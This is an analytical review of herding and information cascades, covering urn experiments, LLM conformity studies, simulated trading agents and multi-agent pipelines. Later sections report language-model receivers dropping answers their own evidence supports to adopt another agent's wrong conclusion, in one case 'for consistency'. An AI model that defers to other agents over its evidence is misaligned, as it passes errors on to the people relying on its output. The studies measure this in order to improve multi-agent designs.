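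In the six-person rounds, people broke a run about 25% of the time when they drew a contrary ball and about 5% of the time when they drew an agreeing one. If the run is on the right urn, one ball in three is contrary, so the chance that the next person breaks it is (1/3 × 25%) + (2/3 × 5%), or 11.7%. If the run is on the wrong urn, two balls in three are contrary and the chance is 18.3%. A break is therefore about 1.6 times as likely when the run is wrong. If the odds in favour of the run were 4 to 1, one break would lower them to about 2.5 to 1, and a second to about 1.6 to 1. Someone who then draws a contrary ball should follow it, because the ball favours the other urn by 2 to 1.

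Goeree and colleagues formalised this with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. Someone who believes that urn A is right with probability π chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λ(1−2π))).

At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach the error-free ones of the basic model. If everyone knows how error-prone the others are, every guess carries some information and the public belief converges on the truth with probability 1. Individual guesses never become perfect, because people still make mistakes even when the public belief is almost certain. The model fitted the data better with the added assumption that people count their own ball as roughly two and a half balls, which agrees with Weizsäcker's finding that people trust their own signals too much.

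Noise has this effect only when it depends on which ball the person holds. If someone contradicts the run equally often whichever ball they hold, later guessers learn nothing from that guess. The randomness in language models' answers would therefore help later readers of a log only if agents contradicted the earlier entries more often when their own evidence pointed the other way, and if readers took those contradictions seriously.

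Noise also makes long runs more convincing. When people sometimes break runs, each guess that continues one is weak evidence that the run is right. At the rates above, each additional matching guess multiplies the odds that the run is right by about 1.08, so five more raise them from 4:1 to nearly 6:1.

In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) found that people reacted to length in this way. Students in Strasbourg guessed in lines of nine, with draws that were right two times in three. About two thirds of them copied after two identical guesses, and almost all did after more than four. A second group saw the same guesses but had draws that were right 80% of the time. In theory, people with such good evidence should always follow it, even against a cascade. They should have broken a cascade on 107 occasions, but did so on slightly less than 35% of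 them. When students reported their beliefs, their confidence kept rising with the length of the run, long after it should have stopped under the basic model.

This fits poorly with the claim that a cascade of a thousand is as easy to break as a cascade of three. Some of the students' reluctance to go against a long run was reasonable, because once the odds favour the run by 6 to 1, a contrary draw with 80% accuracy only reduces them to 1.5 to 1. Koessler and colleagues explain the behaviour similarly, with a statistical model in which people allow for errors in earlier decisions. But if agents read logs as these students read guesses, a wrong entry would be easiest to correct early, and an agent with a better test might still defer to a long enough list.

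People have even more trouble when several of them act at the same time. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people guessed in groups of four, after seeing the guesses of all earlier groups. The second group's guesses may all reflect the first group's, so a careful participant in the third group would correct for the repetition, which can mean giving some earlier guesses negative weight. Participants almost never did this, and on average they would have done better by relying only on their own draws.

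### Nine models and their advisers

Zhong and colleagues (2025) adapted the urn design to language models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Each model played three roles: a clinician choosing between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis (a bowel inflammation), a defence lawyer predicting acquittal or conviction, and an analyst classifying a start-up as a venture capital or a conservative investment. They told the models in the prompt that the two answers were equally likely beforehand.

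In each trial, the model received one private signal, such as a symptom, and the verdicts of one to three advisers, whom the prompt labelled as humans or AIs. According to the prompt, the private signal and each adviser were equally accurate, at 66.7% in the medical scenario, 55% in the legal one and 70% in the investment one. The model had to reason step by step, give an answer and state its confidence on a scale from 50 to 100. Each model completed the 52 trials in each scenario three times.

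The aim was to separate two reasons for agreeing with a majority. One is informational influence, which means using other people's choices as evidence about the truth. The other is normative influence, which means going along with them for approval or harmony. An agent influenced only by information should give an adviser's verdict exactly as much weight as its accuracy justifies.

When the evidence favoured one answer, the models usually chose it. In the medical scenario they picked the likelier illness in 94% of trials when the evidence made it 67% likely, in 99% when it was 80% likely, and in all trials when it was 89% likely. Their average confidence at these three levels was 66%, 77% and 86%, close to the correct figures. They did worst in the investment scenario when the evidence was weakest, choosing the likelier answer in 85% of trials when it was 70% likely.

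At this lowest level, the likelier answer can lead by one signal because two advisers disagree and the private signal decides, or because two advisers agree and the private signal contradicts them. The second case matters most for a cascade, and it matches the position of agent 3 in the software example when its test result is contrary. The published averages combine the two cases, so they don't show how often models followed two advisers who agreed against the private signal. But the combined rates are 85 to 94%, so models must have followed the advisers in most trials of this kind, unless such trials were rare.

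The models differed more from people when the evidence was evenly balanced, either because a single adviser contradicted the private signal or because two advisers out of three did. Models sided with their private signal in 54% of these trials in the medical scenario, 40% in the legal one and 61% in the investment one, compared with 85% for people in the long urn lines. If agent 2 in a live sequence broke ties at the models' rates, Goeree and colleagues' formula gives wrong cascades 28%, 44% and 23% of the time, respectively. If tied agents always followed their own signal, the rates would be 20%, 40% and 15.5%.

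### What the decision weights mean

Zhong and colleagues then estimated decision weights from the models' answers. A weight compares how far a piece of evidence moved the models with how far it should have moved them under Bayes' rule. A weight of 1 means the evidence had the correct effect, below 1 too little, and above 1 too much. The weight acts as an exponent, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 2 multiplies them by 2 to the power of the weight.

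In one legal trial, for example, the private signal is a lack of direct evidence, which points to acquittal with 55% accuracy. One human expert, also right 55% of the time, predicts a conviction. The odds that each is right are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and they point in opposite directions, so a Bayesian would put the chance of acquittal at 50%. The models' weights were 0.81 for the private signal and 1.55 for the expert.

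1. The private signal multiplies the odds of acquittal by 1.22 to the power of 0.81, which is 1.18.
2. The expert's verdict divides them by 1.22 to the power of 1.55, which is 1.37.
3. The resulting odds are 1.18/1.37, or 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.

The models' average confidence in the private signal in balanced legal trials was indeed 46%. If a second expert also predicts a conviction, the same weights lower the probability of acquittal to 39%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 45%. A Bayesian and a model would both predict conviction, but the model would be too confident. In the urn design, then, overweighting other people's verdicts changes an agent's choice mainly when the evidence is balanced, and mostly affects its confidence once the evidence favors one side.

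A weight of 1.55 may sound like a strong pull towards the crowd. To find the accuracy that the models in effect assigned to the evidence, one can raise the true odds to the power of each weight and convert the result to a probability. For advisers, the table uses the weight for humans.

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Weight of private signal | Weight of an adviser | Private signal treated as accurate | Adviser treated as accurate |
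|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

The models treated legal experts who were right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. In the other two scenarios they gave too little weight to all the information, and in the investment scenario they trusted their own signal more than they trusted the advisers. Zhong and colleagues had expected models to favour humans, but in every scenario the models gave almost identical weight to advisers the prompt called human and those it called AI.

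Zhong and colleagues conclude that under high uncertainty models shift from weighing evidence to something like social conformity. The results in the table suggest a more ordinary explanation. The models weighted advisers as if their accuracy ranged only from 58 to 65%, while the stated accuracy ranged from 55 to 70%. A model that treats any adviser as moderately reliable and adjusts too little for the stated accuracy would overweight weak advisers and underweight good ones, even without social pressure.

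The design can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the scenario's wording either, because each accuracy appeared in only one scenario. Something about court cases may make models defer to experts. The medical and investment scenarios differ by barely three percentage points in accuracy, yet private signals counted for less than advisers in one and for more in the other. This looks more like an effect of the scenario than of uncertainty. Running the legal scenario at 70% and the investment scenario at 55% would help separate the two effects.

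Zhong and colleagues also suggest that the pattern was universal among the nine models, because they found no variation between them in their statistical analysis. But the term they used to measure variation covered only a constant lean towards one of the two answers. It didn't allow the weights to differ between models, so it can't show that they were the same. In balanced trials, the models' choices varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o4-mini were the most reliable when the evidence was weak, and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small were the least.

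The experiment's main limitation as evidence about shared logs is that its advisers were scripted. No model's answer became evidence for the next model, so no cascade could form, and the experiment could not show whether runs of wrong answers break or correct themselves. Experiments with simulated traders and with song recommendations do feed models' choices to later models. The prompt also gave the accuracy of each adviser's judgement "in the absence of other information", so models had good reason to count the verdicts as separate evidence. In a log, the third writer has usually read the first two, so its verdict may not be independent. The weights measure how much a model relies on an independent verdict, but not whether it would discount a copied one. Newer models have also replaced all nine that were tested, and the exact weights may not apply to them.

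### Whether the models recognise the experiment

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, and a model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that use groups of language models to simulate human society. It sets out six requirements for such studies, one of which is that the models should not recognise what the experiment is about. The researchers gave the instructions from the studies to six recent models and asked what was being tested. The models identified the experiment in 65% of cases overall, and in about 84% of cases for the 34 studies of conformity and peer influence. An earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers found a rate of 51%, so the problem may be growing as models improve, although the two samples of studies were different.

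The audit also repeated five published experiments with changes meant to remove such flaws. In one of them, from *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had asked a model a multiple-choice question, shown it what other agents supposedly answered, and recorded how often it changed its answer. They worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini and wrote the peer answers into the prompt themselves. When a single peer gave the answer that the model considered second most likely, the model switched 48% of the time on average, compared with 29% when the peer gave the answer it considered least likely. The rates ranged from 9% on a set of fairly easy science questions to 69% on a survey of opinions around the world. Models switched most when they had been unsure of their own answer and found the peer's answer plausible.

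The audit replaced the written peer answers with a round-table discussion, so the model had to infer its peers' views from the conversation. Herding fell, and in some settings it disappeared. The researchers concluded that the original effect was probably an artefact of the method.

Their own figures support a milder conclusion. Over 2,152 observations, the odds that a model changed its answer were 1.54 times as high with written peer answers as in discussion. If models switched 40% of the time in discussion, for instance, they would have switched 51% of the time with written peer answers. That is a clear reduction, but much of the switching would remain. The discussion made the experiment harder to recognise, but it also hid the tally of answers and gave the model a conversation to follow, so the drop can't be attributed to recognition alone. The audit did isolate recognition in another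 of the five experiments, on friendships and enmities in groups of three. There, hiding the purpose reduced the expected result by 26 percentage points, and adding live interaction on its own changed almost nothing.

The objection matters less for agents that share a log than for simulations of people. *The PIMMUR Principles* excludes studies of how a group of machines behaves in its own right. One of its criticisms is that copies of a single model poorly represent a varied human population, but many real teams of agents are copies of a single model. Another is that a model reading fixed text about its peers isn't taking part in a social exchange, but reading fixed text is what an agent does when it opens a log. The written peer answers that Cho and colleagues used are closer to log entries than a round-table discussion is.

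The models may still have recognized the urn experiment, which could have affected the weights that Zhong and colleagues measured. Their prompts give the odds, the private signal and the verdicts in the same form as that experiment. A model that knows this literature could recall that Bayes' rule is the expected method and apply it more carefully than it would in ordinary work. An agent reading a maintenance log doesn't have that cue, and it isn't told that each earlier entry is right 67% of the time. The near-correct confidence figures in the medical scenario may therefore show the best these models could do rather than what they would do by default.

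Comparisons within an experiment are less likely to reflect memorized findings when no textbook predicts the result. Cho and colleagues varied how the prompt presented the peers. When it gave percentages for each answer, models were much more likely to switch if most peers disagreed with them. On factual questions, the correlation between switching and the margin of peers who agreed with the model was −0.37. When the prompt listed each peer with a reason, the correlation was only −0.07, although models switched more often overall (30% of cases instead of 22%). Models also switched more when the prompt listed the dissenting peers first. A model that was reproducing a conformity experiment from its training data would presumably have followed the larger group in every format.

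Reasons also helped groups reach correct answers. Cho and colleagues let each agent in a group of five revise its answer after seeing the other four. When peers gave reasons, the prompt said they had graduate degrees, and the dissenters came first, all five agents ended up on the correct answer for 29% of difficult factual questions. The figure was 18% when the format and order were chosen at random and the prompt didn't mention degrees. Telling the agents to be stubborn or agreeable made almost no difference on these questions. The agents had no private signals, so their switching isn't evidence of a cascade.

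## Simulated traders who see earlier trades

Zhong and colleagues used scripted advisers, but Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models trade an asset in turn and showed each one the earlier trades. Their Federal Reserve paper repeats an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, ran with 32 finance professionals. The models almost never copied one another. However, the asset had a price that usually rose as more traders bought, and a shared log has no such price.

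### Why a moving price removes the reason to copy

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. One trader at a time receives a private signal, white or blue, and can buy one unit, sell one or do nothing. White indicates a value of 100 and blue a value of 0, and the signal is correct 70% of the time. Buyers earn the value minus the price, and sellers earn the price minus the value. A program called the market maker sets the price and takes the other side of every trade. Traders see all earlier trades and prices, but not the signals behind them.

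The design comes from *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998). In its simplest form, the market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given all earlier trades, so the price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, the market maker infers that the trader saw a white signal, which makes the odds 7 to 3 in favour of a value of 100, and raises the price to 70. A second purchase raises it to 84.48.

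In the software example, a third agent would now copy the first two whatever its test showed. In the market, a third trader with a blue signal estimates the value at 70, below the price of 84.48, and should sell even though the asset is still more likely to be worth 100 than 0. A trader with a white signal estimates the value at 93 and should buy. Each trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, however many earlier traders made the same trade. If the price stayed at 50, the third trader should buy with either signal, and a cascade would begin.

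Experiments with people mostly support this. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the theory online with more than 6,400 people and found that a flexible price prevented herding. But some participants traded against the crowd, and even after 20 decisions the price had rarely converged on the true value. Herding can still occur in some markets with a flexible price. Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found both herding and trading against the crowd, mainly among the traders for whom the theory predicts this behavior.

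### One round with a slow price

Copying earlier trades can be profitable if traders know something the market maker doesn't. In Cipriani and Guarino's second market, there is only a 15% chance that news has affected the asset. Without news, the asset is worth 50 and people trade at random. With news, it is worth 0 or 100, and each trader has a 95% chance of receiving a signal. Anyone who receives one knows there is news and that the earlier trades probably reflect signals too. The market maker puts the chance that a given trade reflects a signal at only 14% (0.15 × 0.95), so it moves the price slowly.

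In the seventh round of one session with language models, the earlier decisions were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy. Buys outnumbered sells by three.

1. For the market maker, each purchase multiplies the odds of 100 against 0 by 1.17, and each sale divides them by the same number. A lead of three gives odds of 1.62 to 1 and a price of 61.77.
2. For a trader with a signal, each purchase multiplies the odds by 2.26. A lead of three gives odds of 11.5 to 1, or 92%.
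3. The trader's own signal then raises the estimate to 96 if it is white, or lowers it to 83 if it is blue.
4. Both estimates are well above the price, so the trader should buy with either signal.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to buy on white and sell on blue. Its explanation valued the asset at 70 after a white signal and 30 after a blue one, which would have been correct if nobody had traded yet. It estimated a gain of about 32 from selling on blue, but the correct expected value was a loss of about 21. By the same arithmetic, a lead of two purchases is enough to make copying worthwhile in this market, as it is in the log.

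### What people and models did

Cipriani and Guarino had each participant give a decision for both possible signals, as Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck did, so that they could observe cascades directly. Hansen and Lee did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They ran four sessions of eight rounds with each model in each market, and added a third market in which the price stayed at 50.

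| Market | Traders | Followed either signal | Followed one signal, abstained on the other | Made the same trade on both signals | Abstained on both signals | Copying would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | People | 45.7% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 0% |
| Price adjusts fully | Models | 61.0% | 29.5% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Price adjusts slowly | People | 50.9% | 20.1% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 39.5% |
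| Price adjusts slowly | Models | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Price stays at 50 | Models | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 38.4% |

Hansen and Lee call buying on white and selling on blue "rational", and conclude that the models were more rational than the professionals. This strategy is best when the price adjusts fully, but in the other two markets it was the wrong choice in more than a third of the models' decisions.

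Most of the models' results follow from a simple rule that values the asset at 70 after a white signal and at 30 after a blue one, and ignores the earlier trades. If the price is 70, a model using this rule abstains on white, because buying would bring no profit, and sells on blue. If the price is 84.48, it sells on both signals. All of the models' cascades in the fully adjusting market were of this kind, and went against the crowd. In the slow market the price seldom leaves the range between 30 and 70, and in the fixed market it never does, so a model using the rule nearly always buys on white and sells on blue. The rise from 61% to 97% therefore doesn't mean that the models reasoned better in the slow market.

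The rule can make an agent lose money. When the price had fallen to 15.52, one agent saw a blue signal and bought because it valued the asset at 30. Given the price and the signal, the asset was worth about 7.

The models' explanations support this account. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.7 to classify them, and it labelled nearly two thirds as computing the value from the signal alone. In the slow market, that share was over 99% for both Claude models but only 4% for Llama 3, which gave looser reasons and mentioned the market's history more often. In the fixed market, Llama 3 referred to past trades or the trend in two thirds of its explanations but followed its own signal every time, so a model can mention what others did even when their trades don't affect its decision.

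The prompts may have reinforced the habit, because in every round they showed each agent its own earlier actions and reasons along with the trades. Valuing the asset at 70 or 30 is correct in the first round, but an agent that reads its earlier calculation may repeat it after the trades have made it wrong.

The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. With a fully adjusting price, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 71%, and Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro in less than 40%. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions instead of four, the cascade rate in this market rose from 9% to 20%, about the same as for the professionals. All of these cascades still went against the crowd, so the evidence that models rarely herd is stronger than the evidence that they have fewer cascades than people.

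The professionals weren't keen to copy either. In a revised version of the paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulations to estimate how many of the human cascades followed the crowd. In the slow market, people had an opportunity to profit by copying in almost 40% of decisions but took it in only about 4% of decisions. They often refused to trade at all, and Cipriani and Guarino found that this made prices less informative.

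### Telling the models when to copy

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which they told the models in the prompt when it was optimal to "follow the herd" and whether to buy or sell. They meant this to represent the tuning a financial firm might do. In the slow market, the models then made profitable copying trades in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. With the price fixed at 50, they copied in 44% of decisions when copying was profitable and in 4% when it wasn't.

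This shows that the models would copy when instructed to, which is much easier than working out when others' actions are informative. Even so, Nova Pro never made the same trade on both signals in the slow market. The instructions also seem to have been wrong in places. For three of the four models, copying counted as optimal in 87.5% of decisions, the same share as if it had been optimal in every round but the first. But by the paper's own formulas, a single earlier trade is not enough to justify copying.

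The reported profit is probably also too high. The formula for a trader's estimate treats every purchase as evidence of a white signal, even if the prompt told the buyer to ignore its signal. Seven purchases in a row would give odds of about 300 to 1, but if only the first two buyers had used their signals, the odds should be about 5 to 1. The measure used to judge the models therefore contains the same double counting that naive readers of a log commit.

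Other changes to the prompt had less effect. Making the currency worthless, or worth a million pounds a unit, changed little. When Hansen and Lee told the models to act like typical humans driven partly by greed and fear, the share of decisions in which the models followed their signals rose to 90% in the fully adjusting market.

### Signals in misleading colours

White and blue have no strong associations in finance, but green usually means good news and red means bad. Using green for the good signal and red for the bad one made little difference on average. Hansen and Lee then reversed the two colours and clearly stated the new meanings in the instructions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong in all three markets, selling on good signals and buying on bad ones. Claude 3.7, the only one of the four models that ran in an extended reasoning mode, was mostly unaffected.

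When the price stayed at 50, Llama 3 made the same trade on both signals in every decision. Three quarters of these decisions were optimal herding by the paper's definitions. But the model behaved this way even in the first round, when there were no earlier trades to copy. In one first-round decision, it bought on green, the bad signal, and explained that the asset might still be worth 100. Its agents herded because they shared a bias about colours, and earlier trades had little influence. Without the first-round results, which show how the agents act with an empty log, the behaviour would have looked like a cascade.

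An agent's own evidence can have misleading labels too. A test designed to reproduce a fault may report "success" when the software is broken. If copies of a model all misread that result, they would form the same kind of herd.

### From a market to a log

In a shared log, no price rises as an answer becomes popular, so an agent that writes "cause A" gains just as much from being right if a thousand others have already written it. The lack of herding in the fully adjusting market is therefore weak evidence about logs. The fixed-price market is much closer to a log. Copying is profitable there after a lead of two, as in the basic cascade model, but the models still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions.

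That result would be strong evidence against cascades if the instructions had described the market correctly. The prompt printed in the paper has no separate wording for the fixed-price market and states that the price equals the asset's expected value given all earlier trades. A model that believed this would conclude from a price of 50 that the earlier trades, taken together, favoured neither value, and it would be right to follow its own signal. The experiment can't distinguish models that overlooked the trades from models that trusted the instructions.

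Asking for both decisions in one reply may also have discouraged copying. Only the signal differed between the two questions, which could prompt a model to give different answers. An agent at work would not get this cue, because it has one test result and makes one decision.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also tested in the urn experiment, where the models generally did use other people's verdicts, but the prompt there stated how accurate each verdict was. In the market, a model had to infer what each trade revealed, and it had a price to compare with its own estimate. Hansen and Lee describe the models as "averse to herding", but the difference between the two experiments suggests that how earlier decisions are presented matters at least as much as any general aversion.

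If agents ignore the log and their signals are right 70% of the time, every entry stays at 70% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for late entries in the basic cascade model. Each entry does add independent evidence to the log, but only a reader who takes the majority answer benefits from it.

Simulations of the slow market in the revised paper show the same trade-off over 100 rounds. When all traders followed their own signals, the price settled on the true value. When they copied others whenever copying was profitable, the price usually reached it faster. But in a few runs, misleading signals started a cascade and the price ended up near the opposite extreme, so the average error never fell to zero.

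The March 2026 revision and the slides Hansen and Lee presented that June still report results for the same four models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. They suggest that better models may be less prone to mistakes like the one with the colours. But better reasoning could increase copying. A model that did the arithmetic correctly in the seventh round would have bought regardless of its signal, and in a log that lists only conclusions, it would join the cascade at the third entry.

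## Wrong answers passed to agents that hold the right evidence

The urn players and traders had one weak signal each, so copying others was often the right choice. AI agents doing real tasks often have much better evidence, such as the document that contains the answer. An override occurs when such an agent reads another agent's wrong answer and abandons the answer its own evidence supports. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens after a single message.

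### With and without evidence, with and without the message

Gong and colleagues had one model, the sender, answer a question and write out its reasoning. A second model, the receiver, then answered the same question. They varied whether the receiver had the evidence and whether it saw the sender's message or a placeholder, which gave four conditions for each question. The sender was usually GPT-4o mini. The receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

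The 750 questions came from five benchmarks. In BIRD, the answer is a database query and the evidence is a description of the database. Questions in HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. The table shows the average scores with GPT-4o mini as the receiver.

| Benchmark | Sender wrong | No evidence, no message | No evidence, message | Evidence, no message | Evidence and message |
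|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 61% | 4.7 | 31.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 33.1 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| LBMusique | 44% | 14.6 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| DROP | 18% | 14.2 | 86.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 13% | 25.7 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 74.1 |

A receiver with no evidence gained a lot from the message. A receiver with evidence gained less, and on HotpotQA it did worse with the message than without it. These averages combine two opposite effects. On HotpotQA, the message raised the score from 90.8 to 96.0 on questions the sender got right and lowered it from 57.4 to 37.0 on questions the sender got wrong.

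### How often receivers gave up a correct answer

To find overrides, Gong and colleagues first tested what each receiver could answer from the evidence alone. They ran every question three times without the message and counted it as solvable if the receiver was right at least twice. This gave 2,667 solvable cases out of 3,750 combinations of question and model. With the message, the receivers got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong. The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, which got 24 of 75 solvable questions (32%) wrong.

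The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message, because in many of the 2,667 cases the message was right. Where Gong and colleagues could check the sender's answer, 250 of 279 losses followed a wrong answer. On BIRD, GPT-4o mini by itself could answer only 17 of the 92 questions the sender got wrong, and it got 11 of those 17 wrong after receiving the message.

Gong and colleagues also audited 82 losses and found that in 77 of them the receiver had adopted the sender's exact wrong answer. A model merely confused by extra text would have made more varied mistakes. In another test, they edited correct messages, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On LBMusique, GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 questions it could answer alone, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 13 of 51. On BIRD, the same edit changed only one answer in 113. A conclusion can therefore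 mislead a receiver even when the reasoning above it supports a different answer, but this depends on the task.

Some overrides involve ambiguous questions. One question asked which director is from the US, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter. The evidence described Wang as a Hong Kong-born American and gave Richter's birthplace as Connecticut. DeepSeek answered Richter when alone. After reading a message that chose Wang, it wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang" and then followed the teammate "for consistency". Both men are American, so either answer is defensible, and at least two more of the six examples printed in the paper are similarly ambiguous. Another agent's answer can reasonably influence how a model reads such a question. In other examples the model made a mistake. Asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, it gave the 2005 date from the message, although its passages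 also reported a win in 2010.

In the basic cascade model, agent 2 never gives up its own signal because of one contrary entry. If agents sometimes do, an early error can start to spread at the second entry instead of the third. But most receivers kept their correct answers in most cases, and in a log each of those answers would give later readers a reason to doubt the first entry.

### Four other explanations

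Labeling the message as a teammate's made no significant difference to how often any of the three models switched to a wrong answer, so deference to a colleague probably does not explain the errors. On HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o mini could answer alone and the sender got wrong, GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer 26.6% of the time when the prompt attributed the message to a teammate, 25.0% when it called the source an unverified tool, 28.1% with no label, and 1.6% with no message. The rate was also 25.0% when the prompt said that the evidence took precedence over the draft. With the teammate label, DeepSeek and Kimi switched less often, in 15.6% and 4.3% of cases.

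To test whether the message had an advantage because receivers read it before forming a view, Gong and colleagues had receivers answer from the evidence first and read the message afterwards. Answering first did not protect them when the sender was wrong, so designs that rely on sealed first judgements may have the same weakness.

A second attempt at a question can also change an answer by chance, so a further control put receivers through the same two-step review with either the message or a placeholder. Across three models, on questions that the sender got wrong, 47 answers were right with the placeholder and wrong with the message, while 5 were wrong with the placeholder and right with the message.

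Finally, the receivers might not have thought hard enough. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on HotpotQA made little difference for three of four models, and GPT-5.4's override rate rose from 15% to 32%. On LBMusique, Kimi's rate fell from 91% to 45%, but the test covered only 11 questions. Reasoning helped much more when Gong and colleagues planted the wrong conclusion themselves, with DeepSeek's override rate on HotpotQA falling from 45% to 9%. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well reasoning protects against the mistakes models make naturally.

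The wording of the prompts may explain some of the effect. For LBMusique, 2WikiMultihopQA and DROP, the message appeared under the headings "Reasoning" and "Initial Answer", with no sign that another agent had written it, so a receiver could have mistaken it for its own earlier work. For BIRD, the receiver had to produce the final version of another agent's draft, which may have encouraged light editing despite the prompt's warning that the draft might be wrong.

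### One peer or several

Other experiments differ on how much influence a single peer has. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, asked four open-weight models factual questions and had scripted peers state a wrong answer without giving reasons. A single peer changed the model's answer in at most 10% of cases. Three peers that agreed changed it in 8% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that one dissenting peer was often enough to change an answer when the peer gave an explanation. Their tasks included detecting sarcasm in short texts, where a model has little firm evidence for its answer. How far an answer moved depended more on which model was answering than on which model was the peer.

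Ni and Zou also looked for signs of the original answer inside models that had switched to their peers' answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which the conversation doesn't state. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that had switched still represented the original intermediate fact more strongly than an unrelated one. An agent can therefore write the group's answer while the model still holds the basis for a different one, and a later reader of the log would see only the agreement.

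Wrong peers may also influence models more than correct peers do. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open-weight models the answers of six simulated peers. Models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time when the peers were divided and 62.9% of the time when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six correct peers raised the rate at which models repaired a wrong answer only from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the divided peers already favoured the correct answer, since three gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so moving to six correct peers was a smaller change than moving to six wrong ones. The questions that models first got wrong were probably harder too.

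### Why an extra message should not hurt on average

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected result of a rational decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to work by Frank Ramsey and Hosiasson around 1930. The proof relies on the agent being able to choose the best answer for each message it might receive. The agent can still give the same answer whatever the message, which is all it could do without reading it, so its best plan using the message is at least as good as its best plan ignoring it.

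Suppose an agent's own evidence makes cause A 60% likely, and the agent receives a message from a sender that is right 70% of the time.

1. If the message gives cause A, the agent keeps A.
2. If the message gives cause B, the odds for A fall from 1.5 to 1 to about 0.64 to 1, so the agent switches to B.
3. Out of 100 such cases, the agent loses 18 correct answers by switching and gains 28, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

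If the agent's evidence had made A 90% likely, a contrary message would have lowered that probability to 79%. The agent would then have kept A every time, and its accuracy would have stayed at 90%.

A rational agent can therefore give up some correct answers, so the 297 losses alone do not show that the receivers reasoned badly. The message's average effect on scores is a better indicator. Gong and colleagues tested this effect for every receiver on every benchmark except DROP, always with the evidence present. The message significantly lowered the average score in 13 of the 20 combinations of receiver and benchmark, by as much as 12.7 points for GLM-5 on BIRD. Six of these 13 drops remained significant after a strict correction for running 20 tests.

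Good's theorem assumes that the agent judges the sender's reliability correctly. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that the benefit is only what the agent expects given its own beliefs, and a tip can still mislead. If the agent with 90% accuracy thinks the sender is right 95% of the time, it will adopt the sender's answer whenever they disagree. If the sender is actually right 70% of the time, the agent's accuracy falls to 70%. The receivers had no figures for the sender's reliability, so they may have trusted it too much. The naive reader described earlier makes a similar mistake by taking each entry at face value.

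Results with better senders fit this explanation. When GPT-5.4, which got 84.5% of the HotpotQA questions right, replaced GPT-4o mini as the sender, the average effect on the receiver, also GPT-4o mini, went from −5.7 points to +2.3, though the 2.3-point gain could be chance. Messages with wrong answers could also help. Kimi's wrong messages on LBMusique raised scores by 19 points on questions the receiver couldn't answer alone, usually because the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. They lowered scores by 23 points on questions the receiver could answer alone.

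### How good an error detector has to be

Deleting wrong messages would prevent overrides, but a detector will also flag some correct messages, and losing those is costly. The important measure is the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Deletion pays only if precision exceeds

loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is the average drop in score from deleting a correct message and the gain is the average rise from deleting a wrong one.

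| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that were wrong | 61% | 13% |
| Gain from deleting a wrong message | 10.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Loss from deleting a correct message | 20.7 points | 25.4 points |
| Precision needed to break even | 66% | 94% |
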